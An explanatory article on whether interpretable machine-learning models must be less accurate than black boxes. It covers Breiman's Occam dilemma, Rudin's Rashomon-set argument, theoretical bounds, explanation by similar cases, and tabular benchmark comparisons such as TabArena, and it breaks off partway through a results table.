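# The accuracy–interpretability trade-off in machine learning, and whether retrieving similar past cases escapes it

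## What do accuracy, interpretability and explanation by similar cases mean?

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is a supposed rule of machine learning that a predictive model people can understand will make more mistakes than one they cannot. Machine learning means fitting a program to recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and banks, courts and hospitals use the resulting models in decisions about loans, bail and diagnoses. If the rule holds, they must choose between a model they can check and one that is right more often. Many researchers take the rule for granted. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, reproduce eight published diagrams of it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, deny that there is scientific evidence for it as a general rule. Some of this disagreement arises because "interpretable"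 has several meanings, and a model can fit one of them but not another.

### Accuracy and the main kinds of model

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "repay" or "default" for a loan applicant, or "benign" or "malignant" for a tumour. Developers fit it on a training set of past cases whose true class they know, and hold back other such cases as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier labels correctly. Developers use separate test cases because a program that had only memorised its training set would score perfectly on that set but could still be useless on new cases. Google's machine-learning course treats the test set as a stand-in for future real-world data.

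Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one class is rare. If 95 of 100 applicants repay, a rule that approves everybody is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often also report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, say a defaulter, above a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0, and Google's course compares 0.5 to flipping a coin.

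The main kinds of model differ in how they turn the facts of a case into a prediction. For example, a hypothetical loan applicant has debts equal to 40% of her income, two late payments, and accounts that are six years old on average.

A linear model multiplies each of these features by a weight and adds up the results. With invented weights, her score might be

2.0 − (3.0 × 0.40) − (0.5 × 2) + (0.1 × 6) = 0.4

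Logistic regression, the usual linear model for classification, then converts the score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), which here gives about a 60% chance that she repays. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice.

A decision tree puts the applicant through a series of tests. The first checks whether she has made more than one late payment, and the second checks whether her debts are above 35% of her income. Both are true of her, so she reaches a leaf, an end point of the tree. The tree predicts the most common outcome among the training applicants who reached the same leaf. If 50 applicants reached it and 30 of them defaulted, the tree predicts default, although the linear model put her chance of repaying above one half.

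A generalised additive model (GAM) still adds up one value for each feature, but it takes each value from a curve instead of using a fixed weight. In the linear model, a third late payment lowers the score as much as the first, whereas a GAM's curve for late payments may drop steeply at the first one and then flatten out. Sometimes the sum also includes terms for pairs of features.

Boosted trees are small decision trees, often hundreds of them, that training adds one at a time, each correcting errors the earlier ones left. The model runs the applicant's data through every tree and sums the outputs. Each tree is readable on its own, but nobody can keep hundreds in mind at once. Christoph Molnar's *Methods Overview* describes an exception. If each tree may contain only one test, the result is something like a GAM, because all the trees that test the same feature, such as late payments, add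 up to a single curve. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used GAM, also gets its curves by boosting small trees.

A neural network passes the applicant's numbers through many layers, each of which multiplies them by learned weights and applies a non-linear function. One prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar thinks a person has no chance of following exactly how the inputs lead to the prediction. Partway through, the network has turned the applicant's numbers into a new list of numbers, called an embedding. Training tends to give similar embeddings to inputs that call for similar predictions, so the distance between two embeddings can measure how similar the two cases are.

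The loan applicant's record is a row of tabular data, in which every column means something by itself. Rudin and colleagues class images, sound and text as "raw" data, because a single pixel or word is of little use alone. Neural networks have their clearest advantage on raw data. A short list of weights can explain a credit score well, but even a short list of weights on pixels explains very little about a photograph.

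### Three senses of interpretability

Lipton complained that papers called their models interpretable without settling on a meaning, and he separated several notions that the word had covered.

The strictest sense of interpretability is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The two tests that decided the loan above are easy to simulate. A tree with thousands of leaves is not simulatable as a whole, though Lipton notes that following one applicant from the top to a leaf may still be quick. He concluded that no family of models is interpretable by nature, because a deep tree or a linear model with thousands of features could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Leblanc and Germain go further and treat interpretability as a property of one trained predictor,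 for one task and one person, so ranking whole families makes little sense to them.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and calculation must have an intuitive explanation of its own, even if the whole model is too large for a person to work through. In an EBM with forty curves, for example, a loan officer can look at the curve for late payments and object to its shape. This requirement rules out models built on features whose meaning is obscure. A readable weight can still mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy and weak immunity.

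The remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, originally concerned the training algorithm. Lipton noted that training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, while there was no such guarantee for deep networks. Later surveys applied the term to prediction instead. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to its output. The paper also nests the three senses, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but the reverse need not hold. Under its classification, boosted trees and neural networks have none of the three.

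This matters for k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which labels a new case by a vote of the *k* stored cases most similar to it. Researchers usually call k-NN interpretable only in the sense of algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) illustrates this sense with k-NN, describing it as finding the most similar case and giving the new one the same class. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of sixteen methods, also classes k-NN as algorithmically transparent, while it classes decision trees as simulatable and linear models and EBMs as decomposable. The reason is that k-NN has no weights or curves to examine, and the whole model is the entire store of past cases and a way of measuring distance.

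Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are a little more generous to k-NN. They say it has all three properties when it uses few neighbours, a handful of readable features and a simple distance, because a person could then carry out the procedure by hand. If the features or the distance are complicated, k-NN loses the stronger properties and keeps only the transparency of its procedure. Neural-network embeddings are complicated features, so a k-NN rule that compares embeddings of X-rays is less interpretable than one that compares three facts about a borrower, even though both use the same procedure.

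### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

A black box is a model that turns inputs into predictions in a way people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep networks are usually black boxes because of their complexity. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, is a black box because nobody outside its maker knows the formula. Publishing the formula would make COMPAS much easier to understand, but publishing a deep network would help much less.

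Developers of an interpretable model build in limits from the start. For instance, they might penalize a decision tree for each leaf during training so that it stays small enough to read. For a post-hoc explanation, they leave the black box unchanged and use a separate procedure to account for its prediction. The loan applicant might get a ranking of her features by influence, or a simple linear model that imitates the network for people much like her. Lipton notes that this approach lets developers interpret an opaque model without giving up predictive performance. Rudin objects that the separate account can misdescribe the model.

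The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Molnar asks whether even logistic regression is interpretable by design, since users must convert its weights into odds ratios to read them. But the distinction still reflects a real difference, called faithfulness, in what can go wrong.

A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

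They also give an invented example to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. Suppose a text classifier comes with a display that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking displays more and so make better decisions, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the classifier reached its answer. A test of faithfulness therefore has to examine the model. One common method is to delete the words that the explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction changes, but this assumes that each word contributes independently, which is often doubtful.

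Billa and colleagues hold that a model that is transparent by design guarantees an exact explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs checking. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that puts weights on words. Some researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation before experiments cast doubt on that reading. Billa and colleagues seem right about small trees and linear models, where the explanation is the calculation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg's caution applies more strongly when part of the model is a neural network. They expect that strict faithfulness will rarely be attainable for complex models, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and they would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

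### Explanation by similar cases

People often justify a judgement by pointing to precedents. Doctors cite case studies to support a treatment, and estate agents price a house by comparing it with similar properties. A classifier can come with the same kind of explanation, such as "this tumour is probably malignant because it closely resembles these other tumours, which were malignant".

That sentence can describe two different systems. In one, a neural network classifies the scan by itself. A separate search then finds the five stored scans whose embeddings are closest to the new scan's and displays them next to the diagnosis. Lipton counts this method as post-hoc and traces it to a 1999 paper by Caruana and colleagues. The network would return the same diagnosis if the hospital deleted its archive, and most of the five neighbours might be benign even when the network's answer is "malignant".

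In the other system, the network supplies only the embeddings, and the diagnosis is decided by a vote among the five closest scans. If four of them were malignant, the diagnosis is "malignant". Removing those scans from the archive may change the answer. The user sees the same cases that produced the prediction, not an imitation or approximation of how it was made, and for this reason Billa and colleagues reject the suggestion that k-NN offers no more than a post-hoc explanation does. Molnar even calls an image classifier's prediction "fully explained" once the user has seen the *k* similar images. Those images do explain the vote, but they don't explain why those five scans, among thousands, were the closest.

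*Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) contrasts deep networks, which are accurate but opaque, with k-NN, which lacks important capabilities but bases its predictions on similar cases that people can inspect. A system that combines the two might be as accurate as a black box and also explain its decisions by the past cases it used. Test sets can measure its accuracy. Judging the explanation is harder, because it depends on whether "these were the nearest cases" is a sufficient reason when a neural network determines which cases are nearest.

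## Why do many researchers expect a loss of accuracy, and is the argument sound?

Many researchers expect interpretable models to be less accurate, partly because complicated models have often been more accurate in comparisons and partly because of a short mathematical argument. People who can use any model can still choose an interpretable one, so having the other options cannot reduce accuracy. This is correct if they know which model is best. In practice they choose using a limited number of past cases, and they may choose a better model when they have fewer to choose from.

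### Breiman's Occam dilemma

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known statement of this expectation in his essay "Two Cultures" (2001), which urged statisticians to judge models by how well they predict. He wrote, "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," and called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better.

Breiman's main evidence was a comparison of single decision trees with random forests. The single trees came from CART, a tree-building program that he and colleagues had published in 1984. A random forest is a collection of perhaps 100 trees, each grown with some randomness in the features it may test, and it predicts the class that gets the most votes. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten of his data sets. Its error rate was 3.4% against 12.4% on letter recognition, 6.2% against 17.1% on handwritten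 digits, and 2.9% against 5.9% on breast cancer. The gap was small on diabetes, where the forest's error rate was 24.2% and the tree's was 25.3%. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

He did not think this left statisticians with a painful choice, because he believed they want accurate information about how the features relate to the outcome, and an accurate black box may provide more of it than a readable model that predicts badly. One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients. Predicting that everybody survives is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression on 19 features was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%. He also found from the forest that two interchangeable features carried nearly all the predictive information, though logistic regression had ranked neither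 of them near the top.

However, the hepatitis example does not fit the dilemma well. A forest that used only one of those two features had an error rate of 14.3%, and people can plot a one-feature model as a single curve. Breiman needed the black box to find the right feature, but a readable model could then have kept more than half of the improvement.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the most prominent critic of the trade-off, thinks Breiman tested the wrong simple models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she points out that CART picks its tests by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall, so a mediocre CART tree does not rule out a good small tree. Linear models are also a poor stand-in for simple models in general. For example, a GAM, unlike a straight line, can represent how the risk of reoffending falls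 with age and then levels off. Rudin doesn't blame Breiman, since the computers of his time could not do much better, but she notes that current programs find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had already made a similar objection in his comment on "Two Cultures". He reported that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test cases. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, whereas Rudin considers it the norm. Hoadley's results come from one company's data, so they cannot show whether Breiman or Rudin is right.

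### The DARPA chart

Many researchers know the trade-off from a chart by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which started a programme on explainable AI in 2017. The agency's 2016 call for proposals described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was often the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision trees were the most explainable but less accurate. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrate this with what they call a "notional graph", which has learning performance on one axis and explainability on the other, and shows where neural networks, random forests, decision trees and other families fall. The programme funded research into models that would be more explainable and still accurate, so they did not mean the chart as a reason to give up.

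In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls the chart fictional because nobody generated it from data and neither axis has units. She also doubts that anyone could produce a fair version, because it would have to compare a decision-tree program from 1984 with a modern deep network. She adds that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse. The chart is good evidence of what researchers believed, but neither it nor the eight diagrams that Leblanc and Germain collected are evidence about the models themselves.

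Rudin argued at that time that a trade-off is not *necessary*. She limited her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features, where she saw little difference in performance between complex and simple classifiers once people had prepared the data well. In one of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information.

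She also argued that interpretability can raise accuracy. Her team predicted failures in New York City's power grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. When the data was held constant, all the algorithms performed within 1% of each other. But because the team and the power engineers could read the models, they noticed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A black box could also have used the corrected data, so the gain came from what people learned by reading the models. But according to Rudin, boosting and other complex methods never beat logistic regression on that project.

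### Why a wider class cannot have a worse best model

The mathematical argument needs no chart or data set. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state it without defining interpretability at all. They start with some class of models, H, and suppose that somebody has marked those that count as interpretable. The marked models form a smaller class, H_I, inside H. If R* stands for the lowest error rate on new cases that any model in a class can reach, then

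R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I)

The best interpretable model is a member of H, so the best model in H must be at least as good. For example, every linear model is also a neural network with no hidden layers, so the best neural network cannot be worse than the best linear model.

A small example shows how restricting a model can reduce its accuracy. Suppose a patient recovers only if she takes exactly one of two drugs, A and B, a pattern called exclusive or. All four combinations are equally common, and the model predicts recovery when its score is above 0.5. In the formulas, A and B each equal 1 if she takes that drug and 0 if she does not.

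| Patient takes | Recovers? | Additive score: A + B | With an interaction term: A + B − 2AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | No | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Both drugs | No | 2 | 0 |

The additive score gets three cases out of four right, or 75%, and wrongly predicts recovery for a patient who takes both drugs. No other additive score does better. To get all four right, an additive score would have to put "only A" and "only B" above the cut-off and "neither" and "both" at or below it. This is impossible because, in any additive model, the scores for "only A" and "only B" add up to the same total as the scores for "neither" and "both". More data will not help, and neither will a more flexible curve for each drug. Adding a single interaction term, which applies only when the patient takes both drugs, gets all four cases right.

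This restriction rules out interactions, but some interpretable models include them. A GAM with a term for the pair of drugs solves the problem, and so does a decision tree that splits on A and then on B. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on which interpretable models people are willing to use. It can also depend on how they write a model down. If there were twenty drugs and patients recovered after taking an odd number of them, a decision tree would need about a million leaves, although the rule fits in a sentence. Dziugaite and colleagues allow for this by letting the same classifier count as interpretable when written one way but not another.

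### Why the narrower class can still win

R* is the error rate of the best model in a class, and nobody can look that model up. People fit a model to a training set and get one that is probably somewhat worse. The error rate of the model they end up with has three parts:

error = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error

Irreducible error comes from outcomes that the features do not determine. If 60% of the loan applicants with a certain record repay, no model that uses only the record can be right about more than 60% of them. Approximation error is the extra error of the best model in the class, such as the 25% that additive scores lose on the two drugs. (Dziugaite and colleagues count irreducible error as part of approximation error.) Estimation error is the further loss from choosing a model that is not the best in the class because the training set is limited.

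A restriction can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged. It often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the training set by luck. Invented numbers show how the balance can change with the amount of data:

| Class and training set | Irreducible | Approximation | Estimation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide class, 1,000 cases | 20% | 0% | 6% | 26% |
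| Narrow class, 1,000 cases | 20% | 2% | 1% | 23% |
| Wide class, 1,000,000 cases | 20% | 0% | 0.2% | 20.2% |
| Narrow class, 1,000,000 cases | 20% | 2% | 0.03% | 22.03% |

The narrow class is three points more accurate with 1,000 cases but almost two points less accurate with a million. The table assumes that estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as in the standard worst-case bound, which is roughly proportional to √(d/m) for *m* training cases. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible combination. Additive scores on the two drugs have a VC dimension of 3, because they can't produce every labelling of the four cases, and the interaction term raises it to 4. If *d* is finite, the estimation error approaches zero as the data grow. The argument for the wider class therefore holds for unlimited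 data, but for finite data Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible.

They add a complication that favours wide classes. If the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the bound on the class's estimation error may shrink in proportion to d/m instead of √(d/m), which shrinks much more slowly. With 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, a wide class with a *d* of 100 would then have a bound of 1%. A narrow class with a *d* of 25, whose best model still makes many errors, would have a bound of 5%. The narrow class may then have both higher approximation error and higher estimation error. This can happen in tasks where the input leaves little doubt about the answer, such as recognising objects in clear photographs.

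These are worst-case bounds, and they can make large models look less reliable than they are. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) cites theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often avoid overfitting even when they have more parameters than training cases. The formal treatment also assumes that people decide what counts as interpretable without looking at the training data. Rudin's team in New York departed from this assumption by reading their models and then changing the features.

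### The reply from the Rashomon set

The drug example shows that a simple class can fall short, but not how often this happens with real data. Rudin and her collaborators think it is rare when outcomes are noisy, and they start from another part of Breiman's essay. Breiman noticed that many different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 features for a linear model, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the best. Breiman used this to warn statisticians against trusting the explanation drawn from any one model. Rudin infers that if many models are good, some of them are likely to be simple.

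Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) made this precise in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. The Rashomon set of a class of models contains every model whose training error is at most a small margin θ above the lowest in the class. If θ is 0.01 and the best model is wrong on 20% of the training cases, every model wrong on 21% or fewer belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is in this set.

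The proof that a large Rashomon set contains a simple model also assumes that simple models lie close enough to the complex ones (an assumption about approximation error), so the set's size alone does not guarantee a simple model. For example, suppose a wiggly curve of reoffending risk by age predicts well, and so does every other curve within a certain distance of it. If a smooth curve lies within that distance, it must predict well too.

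Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, then tried to explain why so many data sets have large Rashomon ratios. Their explanation begins with noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and then somebody flips 20% of the labels at random. The model is now wrong on 26% of cases: the 8% it already had wrong whose labels stayed the same, plus the 18% it had right whose labels changed. The variance of its errors rises from 0.09 to about 0.19, so its measured error rate on any one sample becomes less reliable. The differences between models also shrink, so two models whose error rates were five percentage points apart are now three points apart.

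Higher variance makes it harder to generalise from the training set to new cases. Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model *f* whose true error is close to the best satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) · log(N/δ) + √((2σ²/n) · log(N/δ))

Here L is the true error, L̂ the training error, *n* the number of training cases, N the number of such near-best models, and σ² the largest variance among them. Random label noise does not reduce N, and it raises σ², so the limit on the gap becomes looser. A looser limit doesn't prove that the gap itself grows, so the team added noise to four real data sets and fitted decision trees to them. The gap between training error and held-out error grew.

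In the next step, the analyst uses cross-validation, repeatedly fitting each model on part of the training data and checking it on the rest. She sees that her complex models do badly on the held-out cases, so she chooses a simpler class of models. In the tree experiment, cross-validation did select shallower trees as the noise increased. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later paper by Rudin and her collaborators, notes that the analyst has to simplify in this way even if a complex process produced the data.

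Finally, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio. Semenova, Chen and colleagues found this on 19 data sets, and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones. A large share of the models in the analyst's simpler class are therefore about equally good, and she may be able to find an even simpler one among them.

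To apply the theory, Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard algorithms before searching for an interpretable model. If the algorithms all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search is more likely to succeed.

### Where the reply holds

A large Rashomon ratio alone does not show that a class contains accurate models, because it compares models only with the best one in their own class. A class of ten equally bad models would have a ratio of 1. The claim that simple models match complex ones therefore depends mainly on the cross-validation step and the assumption about approximation.

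The cross-validation step is incomplete because analysts can also respond to noise by averaging many models, which reduces the variance without making the result simpler. Breiman's forests work this way, and he recommended averaging as a remedy for the Rashomon effect. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which an average of many four-feature logistic regressions was significantly more accurate than a single one. It is therefore not enough for a shallow tree to beat a deep tree on noisy data. It would also have to match a forest or boosted trees, and only measurements can show how often it does.

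The drug example is a good test of the assumption about approximation. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the model with the interaction term is right 90% of the time and the best additive score 70% of the time, so the gap narrows from 25 points to 20. Semenova, Chen and colleagues cite reports of between 8% and 38.5% label noise in real data sets. At 38.5%, the gap would be under six points. The disadvantage of a class that is too simple would remain, but a small study might miss it.

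Crook and colleagues object more broadly that Rudin has given no independent reason to think that Rashomon sets are large in every domain, or that large ones contain simple models. Noise provides part of such a reason, but only in domains where outcomes are noisy. Like Lipton, they also warn that very large decision trees are not easy to understand.

By 2025 Rudin had made her claim conditional, holding that the Rashomon effect and the trade-off do not occur together if there is enough noise and the simpler class of models can represent the more complex one well enough. She treats computer vision and language separately as non-noisy problems, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, and she accepts that enormous neural networks dominate such tasks. In 2019 she had been more hopeful about vision, and cited networks that compare parts of an image with stored prototypes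 as a way to add some interpretability without losing accuracy.

Breiman's results fit this division fairly well. No method can have an error rate below the irreducible error, and the forest's was 3.4% on the letters data, so those data probably had very little noise. The forest beat the single tree there by nine points. On the diabetes data, both methods were wrong about a quarter of the time, and their error rates differed by only about one point. The letters data set was a table with 16 columns, so a simple model is not always enough for tabular data. But the single trees came from CART, and a better tree program might have narrowed the gap.

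Rudin's argument fits language less well. Crook and colleagues use next-word prediction as their example of a task on which larger models have learned subtle patterns that nobody can state simply. The preceding text rarely determines the next word, so the task is noisy by Rudin's definition. Large models still predict better because no class of simple models approximates them closely. Noise alone is therefore not enough for her argument, which also depends heavily on the assumption that simple models can approximate complex ones.

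Images can also come with noisy outcomes. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a professional society's report on a lecture by Rudin, describes her team's work on a black box that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer years later. The team found that the black box relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and built a much simpler model around that asymmetry. The simpler model performed "nearly as well". The result is promising for raw data, although "nearly" implies a small loss, and the team needed the black box to find out what to look for.

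### The cost of finding a good simple model

Requiring a model to be readable can make an accurate one much harder to find, even when one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that predicts "yes" if every condition in at least one of three lists is true. One list might be "over 60 and a smoker", and another "diabetic and not on medication". When there are many features, no algorithm can reliably find such a rule in a reasonable time, even if one fits the data perfectly, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The task becomes manageable if the learner may express the same rule as a long chain of conditions joined by "and", each of the form "this or that or that". With 20 yes/no features there are up to 64,000 such conditions to consider, which a computer can handle, but the resulting rule may be far too long for a person to read.

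Finding the best small decision tree is also hard in this worst-case sense, and Crook and colleagues cite this as an objection to the Rashomon argument. Rudin answers that programs now find good small trees quickly on real data, and can even list all of them for some data sets. This is a fair answer for small trees on tabular data, but it does not help when nobody knows which features to put in the table.

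Crook and colleagues think the main drawback of interpretable models is often the effort needed to develop them. Developers may need to understand the field, invent meaningful features, examine the results and start again, as Rudin's team did in New York. In vision and language, people often cannot write down the features they use, which is why networks that learn their own features took over. Crook and colleagues therefore add development time to the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. With a fixed amount of time, a team may have to choose between the two, but with more time it may improve both. They also ask that people who try to explain a black box get as much time and expertise as people who build an interpretable model, so that the comparison is fair. Rudin agrees that good interpretable models take work, and thinks high-stakes decisions justify it.

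### Whether the intended use settles the choice

Some philosophers think that much of the dispute goes away once people say what a model is for. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that the trade-off exists, and they think one would be hard to give while "interpretability" remains so vague. The inequality for nested classes proves something narrower, since it concerns the best possible models and not the ones people fit. Grote and Buchholz nevertheless assume for the sake of argument that there is a trade-off. They say a real trade-off requires two goals that people cannot achieve together and a hard choice between them.

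They think a model that predicts reoffending can be both accurate and interpretable, because Rudin's three rules are as accurate as COMPAS. For predicting the shapes of proteins, they think the choice is easy. Accuracy matters more there than being able to follow the calculation, because AlphaFold, a neural network for this task, produces hypotheses that researchers can check by experiment.

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) reach a similar view about astronomy. They argue that astronomers can rely on opaque methods to reconstruct images of black holes, but only where other methods provide an independent check on the results. They see little need to make the opaque methods interpretable where such checks exist.

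Medical imaging is harder for this approach. Doctors want the most accurate diagnosis, but they also need to know when to distrust the model. Grote and Buchholz suggest networks with built-in medical knowledge, which come close to the best black boxes in accuracy, but they admit that "interpretable" then no longer means "simple". If the remaining gap in accuracy is real, someone still has to decide whether it is worth accepting.

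Bail decisions lack the kind of check that makes opaque methods acceptable in astronomy. If a court detains a defendant because a model predicts that she will be arrested again, nobody will ever find out whether the prediction was right.

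## What do comparisons on tabular data show?

On tabular data, the best interpretable models usually come close to the best black boxes in accuracy, but they score lower more often than higher. The accuracy gap is tiny on many credit datasets and large on some datasets of physical measurements. Rudin made her strongest claim about tabular data with meaningful features, so these comparisons are the fairest test of it. No comparison is conclusive on its own, because some leave out black boxes and others include very few interpretable models.

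### Seven GAMs against five black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They compared 14 kinds of model on 20 data sets, ten for choosing between two classes and ten for regression, which means predicting a number such as a price. Seven of the models were GAMs, including the EBM and IGANN, a GAM that learns its curves with small neural networks. The two classical interpretable models were linear or logistic regression and decision trees. The five black boxes were random forests, two neural networks, and the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and CatBoost.

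*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the GAMs' accuracy was competitive with that of the black boxes. Billa and colleagues call the study strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. It is strong evidence against a strict rule, which a few clear exceptions are enough to refute, but 20 data sets are too few to tell how often an interpretable model is less accurate, or by how much. Three of the study's six authors had developed IGANN, so they had some stake in GAMs doing well.

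### TabArena and its ratings

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *TabArena*, from 51 of the 1,053 data sets they reviewed from earlier benchmarks. They excluded duplicates, artificial data, tables derived from images or text, and tables that nobody had a practical reason to predict from. They also excluded data sets with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training cases, and tasks in which future cases differ systematically from past ones. TabArena is a "living" benchmark, meaning that its maintainers keep adding models and publish the results on a public leaderboard.

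The first version compared 16 kinds of model. Most ran with default settings and with 200 randomly chosen alternatives. The team then scored each model in up to three forms: with default settings, with the best settings found (tuned), and as a weighted combination of versions with different settings (tuned and ensembled). The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search, so careless tuning did not put it at a disadvantage.

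The board ranks models by Elo rating, a system that chess players use. Each data set serves as a match between every pair of models, and the model with the better score wins. If one model's rating is *g* points above another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

A model rated 400 points above another wins about ten times for every loss to it. The team set the scale by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000.

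Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that tracks benchmarks, reproduces the official board as it stood in June 2026. The table compares that board with the ratings in the 2025 paper. All the models are tuned and ensembled except TabPFN-3, which ran with default settings.

| Model | Kind | 2025 paper | June 2026 board |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | not yet released | 1673 |
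| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 1513 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 1433 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 | 1417 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1446 | 1375 |
| EBM | GAM | 1292 | 1272 |
| Random forest | Many large trees | 1201 | 1171 |
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear model | 919 | 962 |

In the paper, LightGBM is rated 240 points above the EBM, so it should win on about four data sets out of five. On the later board the gap is 161 points, or about five wins in seven. The smaller gap doesn't show that the EBM improved, because the two boards rate different sets of models and a rating depends on the opponents. On both boards, the EBM ranks below all three boosted-tree programs and above the random forest, the black box that Breiman had graded A+ for prediction.

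Tuning accounts for much of the gap between the EBM and LightGBM. With default settings, the EBM scores 1202 and LightGBM 1206 in the paper's ratings, so each should win about equally often. LightGBM then gains more than 300 points from tuning and ensembling, while the EBM gains 90. But CatBoost scores 1432 without any tuning, so black boxes don't always need tuning to get a high rating.

Ensembling could also have made the EBM harder to read, but only to a limited extent. If a developer averages the scores of several GAMs, the curves for each feature average into one curve, and the result is still a GAM. It may have more terms for pairs of features, because each version can include different pairs. If the developer averages the probabilities instead, the result is not exactly additive. Combining hundreds of boosted trees doesn't sacrifice readability, because they were not readable to begin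 with.

### How large the losses are

An Elo rating reflects how often a model wins but not by how much, so a model that is slightly worse on every data set gets the same rating as one that is much worse on every data set. This makes it misleading for Codesota to call the 160 points between the EBM and LightGBM the "price" of full interpretability. Scores on single data sets are more informative. Erickson and colleagues publish them for all 51 data sets, and the table below gives nine to show the range, again for tuned and ensembled models.

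| What the model predicts | Measure | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | RealMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit trouble (GiveMeSomeCredit) | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Airline customers' satisfaction | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
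| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.849 |
| Strength of concrete | Error | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.13 |
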